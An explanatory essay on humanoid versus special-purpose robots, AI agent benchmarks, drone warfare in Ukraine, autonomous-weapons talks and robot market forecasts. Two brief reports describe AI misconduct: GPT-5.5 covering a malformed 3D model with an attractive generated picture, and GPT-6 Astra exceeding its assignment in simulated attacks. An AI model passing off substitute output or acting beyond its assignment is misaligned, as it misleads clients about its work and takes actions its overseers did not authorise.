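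Their employer, the research institute Epoch AI, has since tried agents on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They concluded that the models could "not yet" automate Epoch. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the same outcome for a group that included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of general ability. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. One small research institute doesn't represent the whole economy, but its staff's work is writing and analyzing data, which ought to suit language models.

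### Why time horizons look so much better

METR's time horizons give a very different impression. METR tests models mostly on software tasks and fits a curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, this was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

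Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 4.2% of the Remote Labor Index, where a typical freelance job takes a person 11.5 hours. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for the model, meaning that it should complete about half of tasks that long. If that applied to all computer work, the model should have passed on roughly half of the index.

The explanation is that success rates on this kind of work don't fall as tasks take humans longer. The Center for AI Safety found that on its projects they stay flat or even rise slightly. Agents can fail at tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a game in real time, yet they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to certain kinds of software tasks and is little help in predicting whether an agent could do an afternoon of an architect's work.

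Horizons also require only a 50% success rate, which is fine for a programmer who can run the code and try again, but most employers would want better from an agent working alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Agents have therefore improved very quickly at work that a computer can check, and more slowly at work that a client has to look at. Since a lot of office work is the second type, general agents will probably take over tasks long before they take over whole jobs.

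### Why software spreads faster than machines

Even an agent that does only some of the tasks can spread quickly, because its maker builds it only once. If a new version can handle tax returns, every customer can have it the same day. A million robots at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion before installation and repairs, and factories would first have to make the motors, bearings and batteries.

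Competitors can also imitate software faster than robots. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. A company that copies a rival's robot also has to set up a production line.

The history of industrial robots shows how slowly hardware can spread. General Motors was the first company to install a robotic arm, in the 1960s. About six decades later, factories had only 177 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*. Much of that delay came from the robots' lack of intelligence, so smarter machines may spread faster, but they will still have to be made, shipped and installed.

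Agents also need physical hardware, since every copy runs on chips and electricity. If demand grows faster than companies can build data centers, agents will become scarce and expensive, and the largest projects may have to wait for computing capacity. But the same chip can serve an accountant in the morning and an animator in the afternoon, anywhere in the world. Unlike a robot, it doesn't need a new gripper for a new task, and it rarely sits idle because it is in the wrong building. For the next several years, agents should replace more hours of work than all robots combined, even if they stay well below the standard of a good employee.

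### What agents could do for special-purpose machines

Agents could lower the engineering cost of a custom machine by designing its gripper, laying out the station and programming the arm. Companies could then afford special-purpose machines for much smaller jobs, and there would be more kinds of robots.

In the 1980s, General Motors built a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to run without people. The Economist recounts that the robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, and GM eventually shut the factory down. The robot arms were probably strong and precise enough. They lacked software that could recognize each car and adjust the program to match, which would have solved at least the first of these problems without humanlike bodies.

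Factories already have about five million robot arms, and a software agent could write new programs for many of them right away. Humanoid makers would need many years to ship that many robots. Some of the arms would first need cameras or force sensors, but those cost much less than a new robot.

Agents are not yet good engineers, though. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models in 11 fields, including hardware design and chip design, and the best model scores only 12% overall. The Remote Labor Index shows how agents can fail at physical design. When GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model and a picture of a redesigned bathroom, its 3D model was malformed, so it made the attractive picture with an image generator instead. Some agents drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A machine shop that cut metal from such inconsistent drawings would waste the metal.

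Drexler's report suggests that engineers could get around this by dividing a large design problem into bounded subtasks, such as proposing a layout, calculating stresses and checking that parts fit. Conventional software can already check many of these, so an unreliable agent could keep proposing parts until one passed. Design may therefore improve faster than the bathroom example suggests, at least where calculation can catch the errors. Friction, wear and dirt are harder to calculate, as the simulation gap shows.

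Automating design also saves less time than one might hope. Suppose a custom station takes a year, with four months for design and programming and eight for ordering parts, installing them and testing. Agents that did the design and programming instantly would cut the project to eight months, only 1.5 times as fast. This is Gwern's formula again, with p equal to one third. Replacing people with software helps less here than in trading, where the human was the slow step, because machine builders must still wait for parts such as gearboxes.

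### What agents could do for humanoids

The same agents could also supply the intelligence that humanoids lack. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Remote work includes mechanical engineering, which requires a sense of how objects behave, and animation, which requires a sense of how bodies move. Binder and Russ Tedrake of MIT both point out that machines already do skilled work under remote control, as they have since the late 1940s, when people began handling radioactive material this way.

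This argument is good, but it applies to an AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, says that current systems are not close to AGI and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. These systems lack real-time control, among other things. They can't playtest a computer game, so they are unlikely to manage physical tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling plate.

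A slower agent could still do the planning and leave the grasping to a smaller, faster model. This would help humanoids more than robot vacuums, because a machine with only one job has little to plan. In the break-even model, agents would lower the number of tasks a station needs by making the station cheaper, and raise it by making the humanoid cheaper. The hypothetical station costs $100,000 a year plus a penny per task, and the competing humanoid costs ten cents per task. If agents cut the station's yearly cost to $70,000 and the humanoid's cost to seven cents, the station would need about 1.17 million tasks a year to break even instead of 1.11 million. The two effects nearly cancel, although both machines become much cheaper to use and take work from people.

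The net effect therefore depends on whether the cost of engineering special-purpose machines falls further than the humanoid's cost per task. Engineering is computer work, so agents can start on it now, while the humanoid's cost per task also includes wear, charging and broken wrists. This gives special-purpose machines an early advantage, but humanoids could gain more later if agents learn to control hands in real time.

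Even then, the gain might go to robots that aren't humanlike. Binder himself doesn't expect the robots to look much like people. He points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, so a patient and intelligent controller can do a lot with a simple gripper. Factory power drills have handles only because people hold them, and a robot could have the drill mounted directly on its arm.

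### Could machines multiply as fast as software?

Robots would lose much of their disadvantage if they could build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how this could happen in three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots run the factories and build more robots, roughly doubling their number every year with present technology. Much later, molecular machines could copy themselves in days or weeks.

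Their first stage is a problem for humanoid makers because people already have excellent hands. If an agent can use a camera and an earpiece to talk an untrained worker through rewiring a control cabinet, a company gets flexible physical labor without buying a robot. Capable software could therefore reduce the need for humanoids for some years before it improves them.

Binder estimates the speed of the second stage from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity aluminum makers buy. He assumes that robots can do all the work and that nearly all output goes into building more capacity. With 2017 production methods, physical output would then double about once a year. He argues that today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no workers for the extra factories. If people kept half of the output for themselves,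 output would double every 20 months.

He allows for a slower start. Machine tools and automated factories would be scarce at first, so total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years. If that means 30 million a year after four years, output would have to double every eight or nine months, starting from the 600,000 industrial robots that factories now install annually.

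Robots would be a good investment if they worked as well as he assumes. A $30,000 robot that replaces labor costing $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. But this counts only the price of the machine. If the buyer also spends $120,000 on installation and safety, as Kelkar's ratio implies, it takes about 30 weeks, and repairs would add to that. That is still an excellent return, so integration costs would slow the boom but not prevent it.

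The strongest objection is that physical projects take time, however clever the people or machines in charge. A mine can take three years to open, a power plant or chip factory needs permits and specialized equipment, and concrete has to set. One can't simply answer that robots work at night. Let r be the rate at which capital produces new capital, and suppose that everything takes L years to build. The growth rate g then satisfies

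g = r × e^(−gL)

because the capital that opens today comes from the smaller economy of L years ago. If output would double every year without any delay, r is about 0.69, and delays have the following effect.

| Average construction delay | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 3.1 years |

Delays slow the explosion a lot but don't stop it. This roughly agrees with Binder, who finds that output still doubles in well under two years once he includes construction time. A three-year delay for mines alone matters even less. An economy that doubles every year can start eight times as many mines as it needs now, and they will be ready three years later, when it is eight times as large. This is feasible because mining is only about 1% of output.

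Persuading someone to start these projects is harder. If investors can double their money in a year by building robots, a mine that opens in three years has to return eight times its cost to compete. Few people would bet on returns that high in an economy nobody has seen before, so the slow industries would probably fall behind and become bottlenecks. The formula also doesn't account for permits that a government refuses to issue.

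Tasks that robots can't do are another possible bottleneck. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That works only if they can all learn the remaining task. If only one worker in ten can do it, as might be true of repairing high-voltage equipment, labor would run short once production had doubled. Better AI instruction would raise that share, but the last tasks left to humans are likely to be those that need the most manual skill.

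The input-output tables can't settle this, because they describe an economy with people in it. Binder notes that in 1945 Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, predicted American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percent. That was an impressive forecast, but for an economy growing at an ordinary pace with human workers. There is also surprisingly little research on the engineering side. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, almost nobody takes a specific technology, assumes a certain number of capable AI workers, and estimates how long they would need to develop it. A robot hand would be a good place to start. If a hand has to survive two years of continuous use, engineers can run the test faster or on a hundred hands at once, but they can't replace the test with thinking.

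If an industrial boom did happen, most of its machines would probably be specialized. Binder describes a workforce of robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases of many sizes. Dedicated stations also beat humanoids at high-volume work, such as making tens of millions of similar motors. General-purpose robots would have their best chance in an economy that redesigned its products every few months. A special-purpose station might then become obsolete before it had paid for itself, unless agents could redesign the station just as quickly.

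## Which kind does war favour?

General-purpose robots have played almost no part in the war in Ukraine, even though the war resembles an economy that redesigns its products every few months. Both armies rely on cheap drones, many of which fly only once. Ukraine's defense ministry cleared 413 drone models for its forces in the first half of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry increases drones cleared for frontline use by nearly a third* (2026).

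The ministry claims that its drone units hit more than a million verified targets between January and mid-July, and that drones now account for about 90% of the Russian targets its forces strike. Hodunova (2026) adds in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* that the monthly total rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. These figures come from one side, and a "target" can be anything from a command post to another drone. But the growth is probably real, because the ministry's procurement agency also awarded $7.5 billion in drone contracts in the first half of the year, twice as much as in the same period of 2025.

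Production is harder to measure. РБК-Україна's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) reports a deputy defense minister's statement that Ukraine planned to build more than seven million drones in 2026. Independent analysts expect five or six million, up from about four million in 2025, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026). The ministry's October figures cover orders and deliveries, although Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents them as production. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that, in those figures, orders for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using video from the drone's camera, were already 54% above the 2025 total.

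Seven million drones a year would be about 580,000 a month, nearly as many as the industrial robots that the world's factories install in a year. But most of these drones are probably not robots by ISO's definition, because a pilot steers them.

### A machine that makes one trip

Some of these drones are very cheap. Russia's Molniya has a plywood body and foam wings, and UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* (2026) puts the materials at less than $500. It makes a short flight in the open air, so it does not need to open doors or climb stairs.

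The acceptance of loss matters even more. If a machine costs C and has a probability q of being destroyed on each mission, the average loss per mission is

qC

A drone that explodes on its target has a q of 1. It will never do a second job, so the ability to do other jobs is worth nothing. A machine meant to return can spread its cost over more trips, but not many if the route is dangerous. With a 5% chance of loss per trip, a hypothetical $100,000 robot costs an average of $5,000 a trip in losses alone, compared with $500 for a $10,000 cart.

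The job of a military drone changes quickly, which should favour general-purpose machines. *Race for the skies* (Defence24, 2026) reports that Ukraine asked its engineers in 2024 for drones that could intercept targets flying at up to 150 km/h, and that by 2026 about half of the Shahed-type attack drones Russia was making had jet engines. But an army that uses up its drones within months has few outdated ones to scrap. FPV drones also share a basic frame, and soldiers can turn the same drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing what it carries.

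Interceptors are also the clearest case of a cheap machine stopping a more expensive one. Defence24, a trade publication, estimates that an interceptor costs $1,000 to $2,000 and says that a Shahed costs significantly more. UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily* (2026) reports that Denys Shmyhal, then Ukraine's defense minister, gave no prices but said that interceptors save expensive air-defense missiles. He also said that Ukraine had made more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December 2025 and January 2026. That is about 45,000 a month, or nearly eight for each of the 5,800 Shaheds that Russia makes. Eight interceptors would cost at most $16,000, while published estimates for a Shahed usually run to tens of thousands of dollars. Ukraine could therefore miss a Shahed seven times, hit it with the eighth interceptor and still spend less than Russia, not counting radars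 and crews. A Patriot missile costs millions, far more than the Shahed it would destroy.

### Who chooses the target

Military drones differ in how much the pilot still does.

| Kind | Who chooses the target | Who steers the last stretch | Evidence of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Pilot | Pilot | Probably most drones in use |
| Partly automated | Pilot | Software | Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 |
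| Self-targeting | Software | Software | Dozens detected a day near Zaporizhzhia in late 2026 |

The figure of 10,000 drones comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS. Those drones made up about 0.5% of the nearly two million that Ukraine built in 2024. The last row relies on Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, as quoted in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*.

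Radio jamming is the main reason for automating the last stretch of the flight. An ordinary FPV drone receives commands and sends back video by radio, and a jammer drowns out these signals with noise. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the drone is 5 km from its pilot and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer, the noise reaches it 100 times more strongly than the commands, so the pilot tends to lose control just before the drone arrives. Software on board can keep following a target the pilot has already picked.

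According to CSIS, this raises the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20% to between 70 and 80%. At 15%, a hit takes almost seven drones on average, while at 75% it takes 1.3. If a drone costs c and the guidance module costs a, the module saves money when

(c + a) / 0.75 < c / 0.15

or when a is less than 4c. An army could therefore pay up to $2,000 to add guidance to a $500 drone. CSIS based its study on interviews with officers and manufacturers, who may be optimistic, but even half the improvement would justify a module costing a few hundred dollars.

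Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy, by replacing the radio link with a thin fiber-optic cable that carries commands and video. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, but it keeps a person in control. Much of the demand that jamming created has therefore gone to a better link between pilot and drone.

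Self-targeting drones are newer. CSIS found in March 2025 that no system in Ukraine found, selected and attacked targets entirely without people. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had directed it towards a gas station, but its software chose the target at the end of the flight, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Engineers had apparently trained the software to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

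Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones to kill earlier. The drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy says that about two years ago ten quadcopters in "Terminator" mode searched an area near Bakhmut and killed several soldiers without a link to an operator. There is no video of the attack, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* adds that the defense ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of a strike, but officials are discussing with companies whether to relax the rule.

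The AI-equipped drones that Russia now sends against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv still make many mistakes, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Beskrestnov says that when jamming keeps some of these drones from identifying a target over Kyiv, they keep searching until they run out of fuel, while others may strike without a precise identification (Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026)). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) argued that navigation is fairly easy for a drone and that deciding whether a particular truck holds particular people is far harder, but the propane-tank drone failed even at navigation.

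### Two humanoids and thousands of carts

In February 2026 the American startup Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. One of its founders said they were there for reconnaissance, while its chief executive emphasised their use for moving cargo. The robots could lift only 20 kg and weren't waterproof, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the trials showed a humanoid at the front needs stronger joints, a longer-lasting battery and the ability to get up after a fall.

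Foundation says its next model can carry 91 kg and keeps out rain and dust. The company plans to start production in early 2027, but it ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* gives an estimated lease price of $100,000 a year for the first model, enough to buy 50 to 100 interceptor drones. Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, according to Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front*. Ukraine's drone contracts for half a year were worth about 300 times as much.

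There is a reasonable case for using humanoids in urban combat, but that is only a small part of what armies need machines to do. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told CNBC that a city's stairwells, ladders and basements were built for human movement, which could give humanoids an advantage over tracked or four-legged robots in some situations. A small drone can fly down a stairwell, but it can't open a heavy door at the bottom or bring a crate back up. The built-for-humans argument is therefore stronger in a ruined apartment block than in a flat warehouse.

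Wheeled and tracked robots already do most of the carrying. Politis, citing Ukrainian state media, reports thousands of ground-robot missions in January 2026 alone, mainly to bring ammunition, weapons and supplies to the front. A low cart can also carry a wounded soldier lying down, which would be much harder for a two-legged robot. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects economies of scale to favour these simpler machines despite Ukraine's interest in humanoids.

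Dozens of ground robots also fought near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, clearing mines and firing machine guns with FPV drones overhead and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled the robots remotely, so it still relied on human judgment.

### General software behind narrow machines

General AI has a better chance at headquarters, where much of the work is reading and writing. Armies publish little about how they use general language models, so the evidence is thin. The nearest well-documented example is Griselda, a Ukrainian tool that extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS claims that AI replaces 99% of human labor in this kind of sound and text analysis. The figure probably refers to the hours spent listening and reading, since someone still has to decide what to do with the results.

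Software like this complements drones. Ukraine increasingly requires its drones to send their footage to shared systems such as Delta, which shows commanders where both armies are. As the number of drones grows, they produce more video and messages than people can review, and better analysis identifies more useful places to send them. A humanlike agent that drafted plans from this material would increase the demand for task-specific machines.

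The software on board, by contrast, is currently narrow. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets because these models run on cheap chips and are quick to update. They sell them as modules that fit an FPV drone, a long-range drone or the gun turret of a ground vehicle, so even this narrow software isn't limited to one type of machine. A larger model might have recognized that a gas station would have civilians around it, but it would need a more expensive computer, which would be lost when the drone hit its target.

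Errors at headquarters can also be deadly. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) explains that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems help to produce lists of suspected targets and are not autonomous weapons. But a person who approves a long list in a hurry may do so automatically. A general agent could also exceed its assignment, as GPT-6 Astra did in simulated attacks.

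### Talks in Geneva

International negotiators define autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). This definition would cover a humanoid soldier that chose its own targets but not a remotely piloted drone. New rules would therefore restrict autonomous targeting but leave armies free to choose a weapon's physical form.

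No treaty specifically covers these weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. Talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Campaigners wanted the November conference to set a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

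More than 100 countries favored a treaty, and Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Russia obstructed stronger terms and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents and mentions proposals for a separate process outside the UN framework. Such a process would avoid the veto, but the countries whose weapons matter most probably wouldn't join.

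The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. Such rules would ban the "Terminator" mode but probably allow an interceptor that hunts other drones. So even under a strict treaty, armies would have plenty of reasons to buy narrow machines.

### Do the lessons carry over to civilian markets?

A strike drone that misses one time in four is still a good weapon, but a delivery drone that crashed that often would soon lose its permission to fly, much as Waymo lost its access to California's freeways. Civilian machines also have to last, and a home robot that survives thousands of jobs has time to earn back the extra price of its versatility. The success of disposable drones is therefore weak evidence about whether households will want one versatile robot or several specialised ones.

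Labor costs also differ between armies and civilian firms. An army can dedicate a pilot to a short flight that may destroy an expensive vehicle, but a parcel company can't pay a pilot for every package. Civilian firms therefore need autonomy to save wages, even where nobody is jamming signals. Connecting the drone to its pilot by cable wouldn't help them, because they would still have to pay the pilot.

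Parts and software carry over more easily between military and civilian machines. Ukrainian experts examining wreckage of Russia's self-guided drones found that the drones' computer was an Nvidia module sold for civilian robots. Cummings had expected civilian firms to lead in autonomy and armies to draw on their work. Wartime demand could now lower the cost of motors, cameras and satellite-free navigation for inspection and delivery drones, but it does little to improve robot hands.

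The humanoid trial may be more relevant to civilian buyers than the drones. An army doesn't have to wait for a safety standard before sending out a robot that might fall over, and it has a stronger reason than any warehouse to replace people, since the job may kill them. Phantom's battery life, joints and resistance to rain still fell short. Mud and shellfire make a front line much harsher than a factory, so the result doesn't rule humanoids out indoors, but short battery life will also be a problem in a warehouse.

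## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) forecasts that annual shipments of humanoid robots will rise from 20,000 in 2025 to 10 million in 2035, even though it lists six obstacles to large-scale use, including short battery life, high costs, fragile hardware and immature safety standards. Other forecasts for 2035 are far lower. *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), from the market research firm Interact Analysis, forecasts just over 700,000 shipments that year and places the commercial turning point in 2032.

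Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) forecasts 1.4 million humanoid robots in 2035. The bank seems to have kept to that figure. In a later article, it expects South Korean companies to make 412,000 robots in 2035, or 30% of world production, which implies a total of about 1.4 million.

Revenue forecasts differ even more. The consultancy Roland Berger forecasts $300 billion for 2035 in its baseline case, 20 times what Interact Analysis expects, and $750 billion in its optimistic case. Sales of the 10 million robots Bank of America forecasts could reach $300 billion at $30,000 each, but the 700,000 Interact Analysis forecasts would have to sell for about $430,000 each to bring in as much.

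Other forecasts cover different years or machines. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) predicts more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050. Counterpoint expected over 50,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, according to The Standard. The International Federation of Robotics publishes forecasts for industrial robots, and Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) covers driverless taxis, both of which are built for one job.

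| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What it counts | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | September 2026 | 806,000 in 2029 | Industrial robots installed in a year | Represents the robot industry |
| Counterpoint | August 2026 | Over 50,000 in 2026 | Humanoids shipped, including wheeled ones | Sells market research |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | Over 700,000 in 2035 | Humanoids shipped in a year | Sells market research |
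| Goldman Sachs | February 2024 | 1.4 million in 2035 | Humanoids shipped in a year | Bank |
| Bank of America Institute | March 2026 | 10 million in 2035, 3 billion in 2060 | Humanoids shipped in a year, then humanoids in use | Bank |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | Over 1 billion in 2050 | Humanoids in use | Bank |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2026 | 6 million in 2035 | Robotaxis in commercial fleets | Bank |

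The banks could profit from enthusiasm about robots, and in its full report Goldman Sachs (2024) warns investors of a possible conflict of interest. But similar interests can't explain why two banks' forecasts for 2035 differ sevenfold.

### Homes, factories and robots of other shapes

The banks also disagree about who will use humanoids. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of humanoids to do repetitive, simple and structured work in 2050, with only 80 million in homes. Bank of America expects three billion humanoids in 2060, with 62% of them, or almost 1.9 billion, in homes. For both to be right, households would have to acquire about 1.8 billion humanoids between 2050 and 2060.

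Morgan Stanley expects humanoids to do repetitive, structured work, which is an odd use for a general-purpose robot because such work favors special-purpose machines. Bank of America expects them to work in homes, which suits them better because a home has many small jobs, but this depends on robots having much better hands and being safe around children.

Morgan Stanley doesn't expect humanoids to outnumber other robots either. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's Heavyweight Robotics Almanac* (2025) reports that the bank expects 6.5 billion robots of all kinds to be in use in 2050. A billion humanoids would be about 15% of them. In the near term, the bank sees the most potential in small drones and home robots.

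Humanoids do better by revenue. According to Maliarenko's *$25 trillion in revenue*, the bank expects humanoids and robotaxis together to bring in more than half of that $25 trillion in 2050. Its analyst Adam Jonas roughly estimated the labor robots could compete for at $40 trillion, by multiplying four billion workers by $10,000 each. This calculation can't show whether robots will be able to do the work or what shape they will have.

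Goldman Sachs forecasts a much bigger market for robotaxis than for humanoids in 2035, at $415 billion compared with $38 billion. The comparison is rough because the humanoid forecast is two years older and covers one-time sales of robots, while the robotaxi forecast covers recurring fares. The robotaxi forecast also assumes fast growth, from about 7,000 vehicles worldwide in 2025 to a million in 2030, or 170% a year. Waymo's fleet recently took most of a year to grow by half.

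The same article predicts that driverless trucks will match the cost of human-driven ones in the United States in 2028. Goldman Sachs puts the driverless cost at $8.56 a mile in 2025 and $2.03 in 2035. If that cost fell by the same percentage every year, it would still be about $5.50 in 2028, twice the cost of a truck with a driver. The forecast can therefore be right only if most of the savings come in the first three years.

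Some of the largest robot forecasts cover much more than humanoids. Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts 1.3 billion "AI-robots" by 2035. Even Bank of America's forecast adds up to only 29 million humanoids by then, so nearly all of Citi's robots must be other kinds of machine.

### When could humanoids outsell industrial robots?

Suppose humanoid shipments start at H and grow at a yearly rate h, while industrial robot installations start at I and grow at a rate i. Humanoids catch up after n years, where

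n = ln(I / H) / ln((1 + h) / (1 + i))

Counterpoint forecasts 50,000 humanoid robots for 2026, while the International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 industrial robot installations that year. The federation's forecast for 2029 implies growth of about 7% a year. Bank of America forecasts that humanoids will increase from 20,000 to 10 million in ten years, which is growth of 86% a year.

The bank expects growth to start well above that average, with shipments more than quadrupling in 2026 and more than tripling in 2027, then growing by about 56% a year until 2035. The table therefore includes that later rate, as well as a more cautious 40%.

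| Year | Humanoids at 86% | Humanoids at 56% | Humanoids at 40% | Industrial robots at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 655,000 |
| 2029 | 322,000 | 190,000 | 137,000 | 806,000 |
| 2031 | 1.11 million | 462,000 | 269,000 | 0.93 million |
| 2033 | 3.85 million | 1.12 million | 527,000 | 1.06 million |
| 2036 | 24.8 million | 4.27 million | 1.45 million | 1.31 million |

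Humanoids would overtake industrial robots in 2031 at the highest rate, in 2033 at the middle one and in 2036 at the lowest. Even 40% would be fast by historical standards. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls 38% a year over eight years a very high growth rate for any complex technology. The total number of SpaceX Falcon 9 launches grew at that rate, and the rocket's success surprised him. But humanoid shipments will probably have tripled in 2026, and a small robot is much easier to mass-produce than a rocket.

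The year when humanoids overtake industrial robots also depends on the starting number. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. If their sales grow by the same 86% a year, they will overtake industrial robots in 2034 instead of 2031.

Humanoids could outsell industrial robots in 2031 without doing more work. In the first half of 2026, about 18% of humanoids went to factories and warehouses. At that share, factories and warehouses would get about 200,000 of the 1.11 million humanoids forecast for 2031, compared with more than 900,000 new industrial robots. Humanoids are further behind household robots. Even if their sales grew by 86% a year, they would not reach the 2025 sales of consumer robots until 2037.

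### Huang, Brooks and the changing meaning of "humanoid"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects robots to become popular "in a couple of years" and then to become one of the largest industries, according to Maliarenko. Nvidia sells chips for robots, so he has an obvious interest in promoting them. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will remain unsafe to be near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems.

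These views conflict less than they seem to. Brooks allows that robots' dexterity may improve markedly within ten years and still be pathetic, because they are so far behind people today. So Huang could sell many chips for robots even if their hands remain poor. A better test would be whether companies can profitably use humanoids for varied manual work, without subsidies or hidden human operators.

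In his 2025 essay, Brooks predicts that humanoids will change shape over the next fifteen years. Wheels will replace their feet, two at first and later perhaps more. Some will have one arm and others three, many will have simple grippers or suction cups instead of fingers, and some will have eyes in their hands. He thinks people will still call them all humanoids, even though they will be different machines for different specialized jobs.

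If he is right, a bank that predicted 10 million humanoids could count three-armed machines on wheels that only unload trucks as humanoids, and the sales figures would appear to support Adcock.

### When general software agents might arrive

Forecasts for software are just as far apart. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published median dates for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

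In July 2026, the community forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question also requires enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car, so it is partly a forecast about manipulation. Brooks, by contrast, expects robots' hands to remain pathetic for several years after that date.

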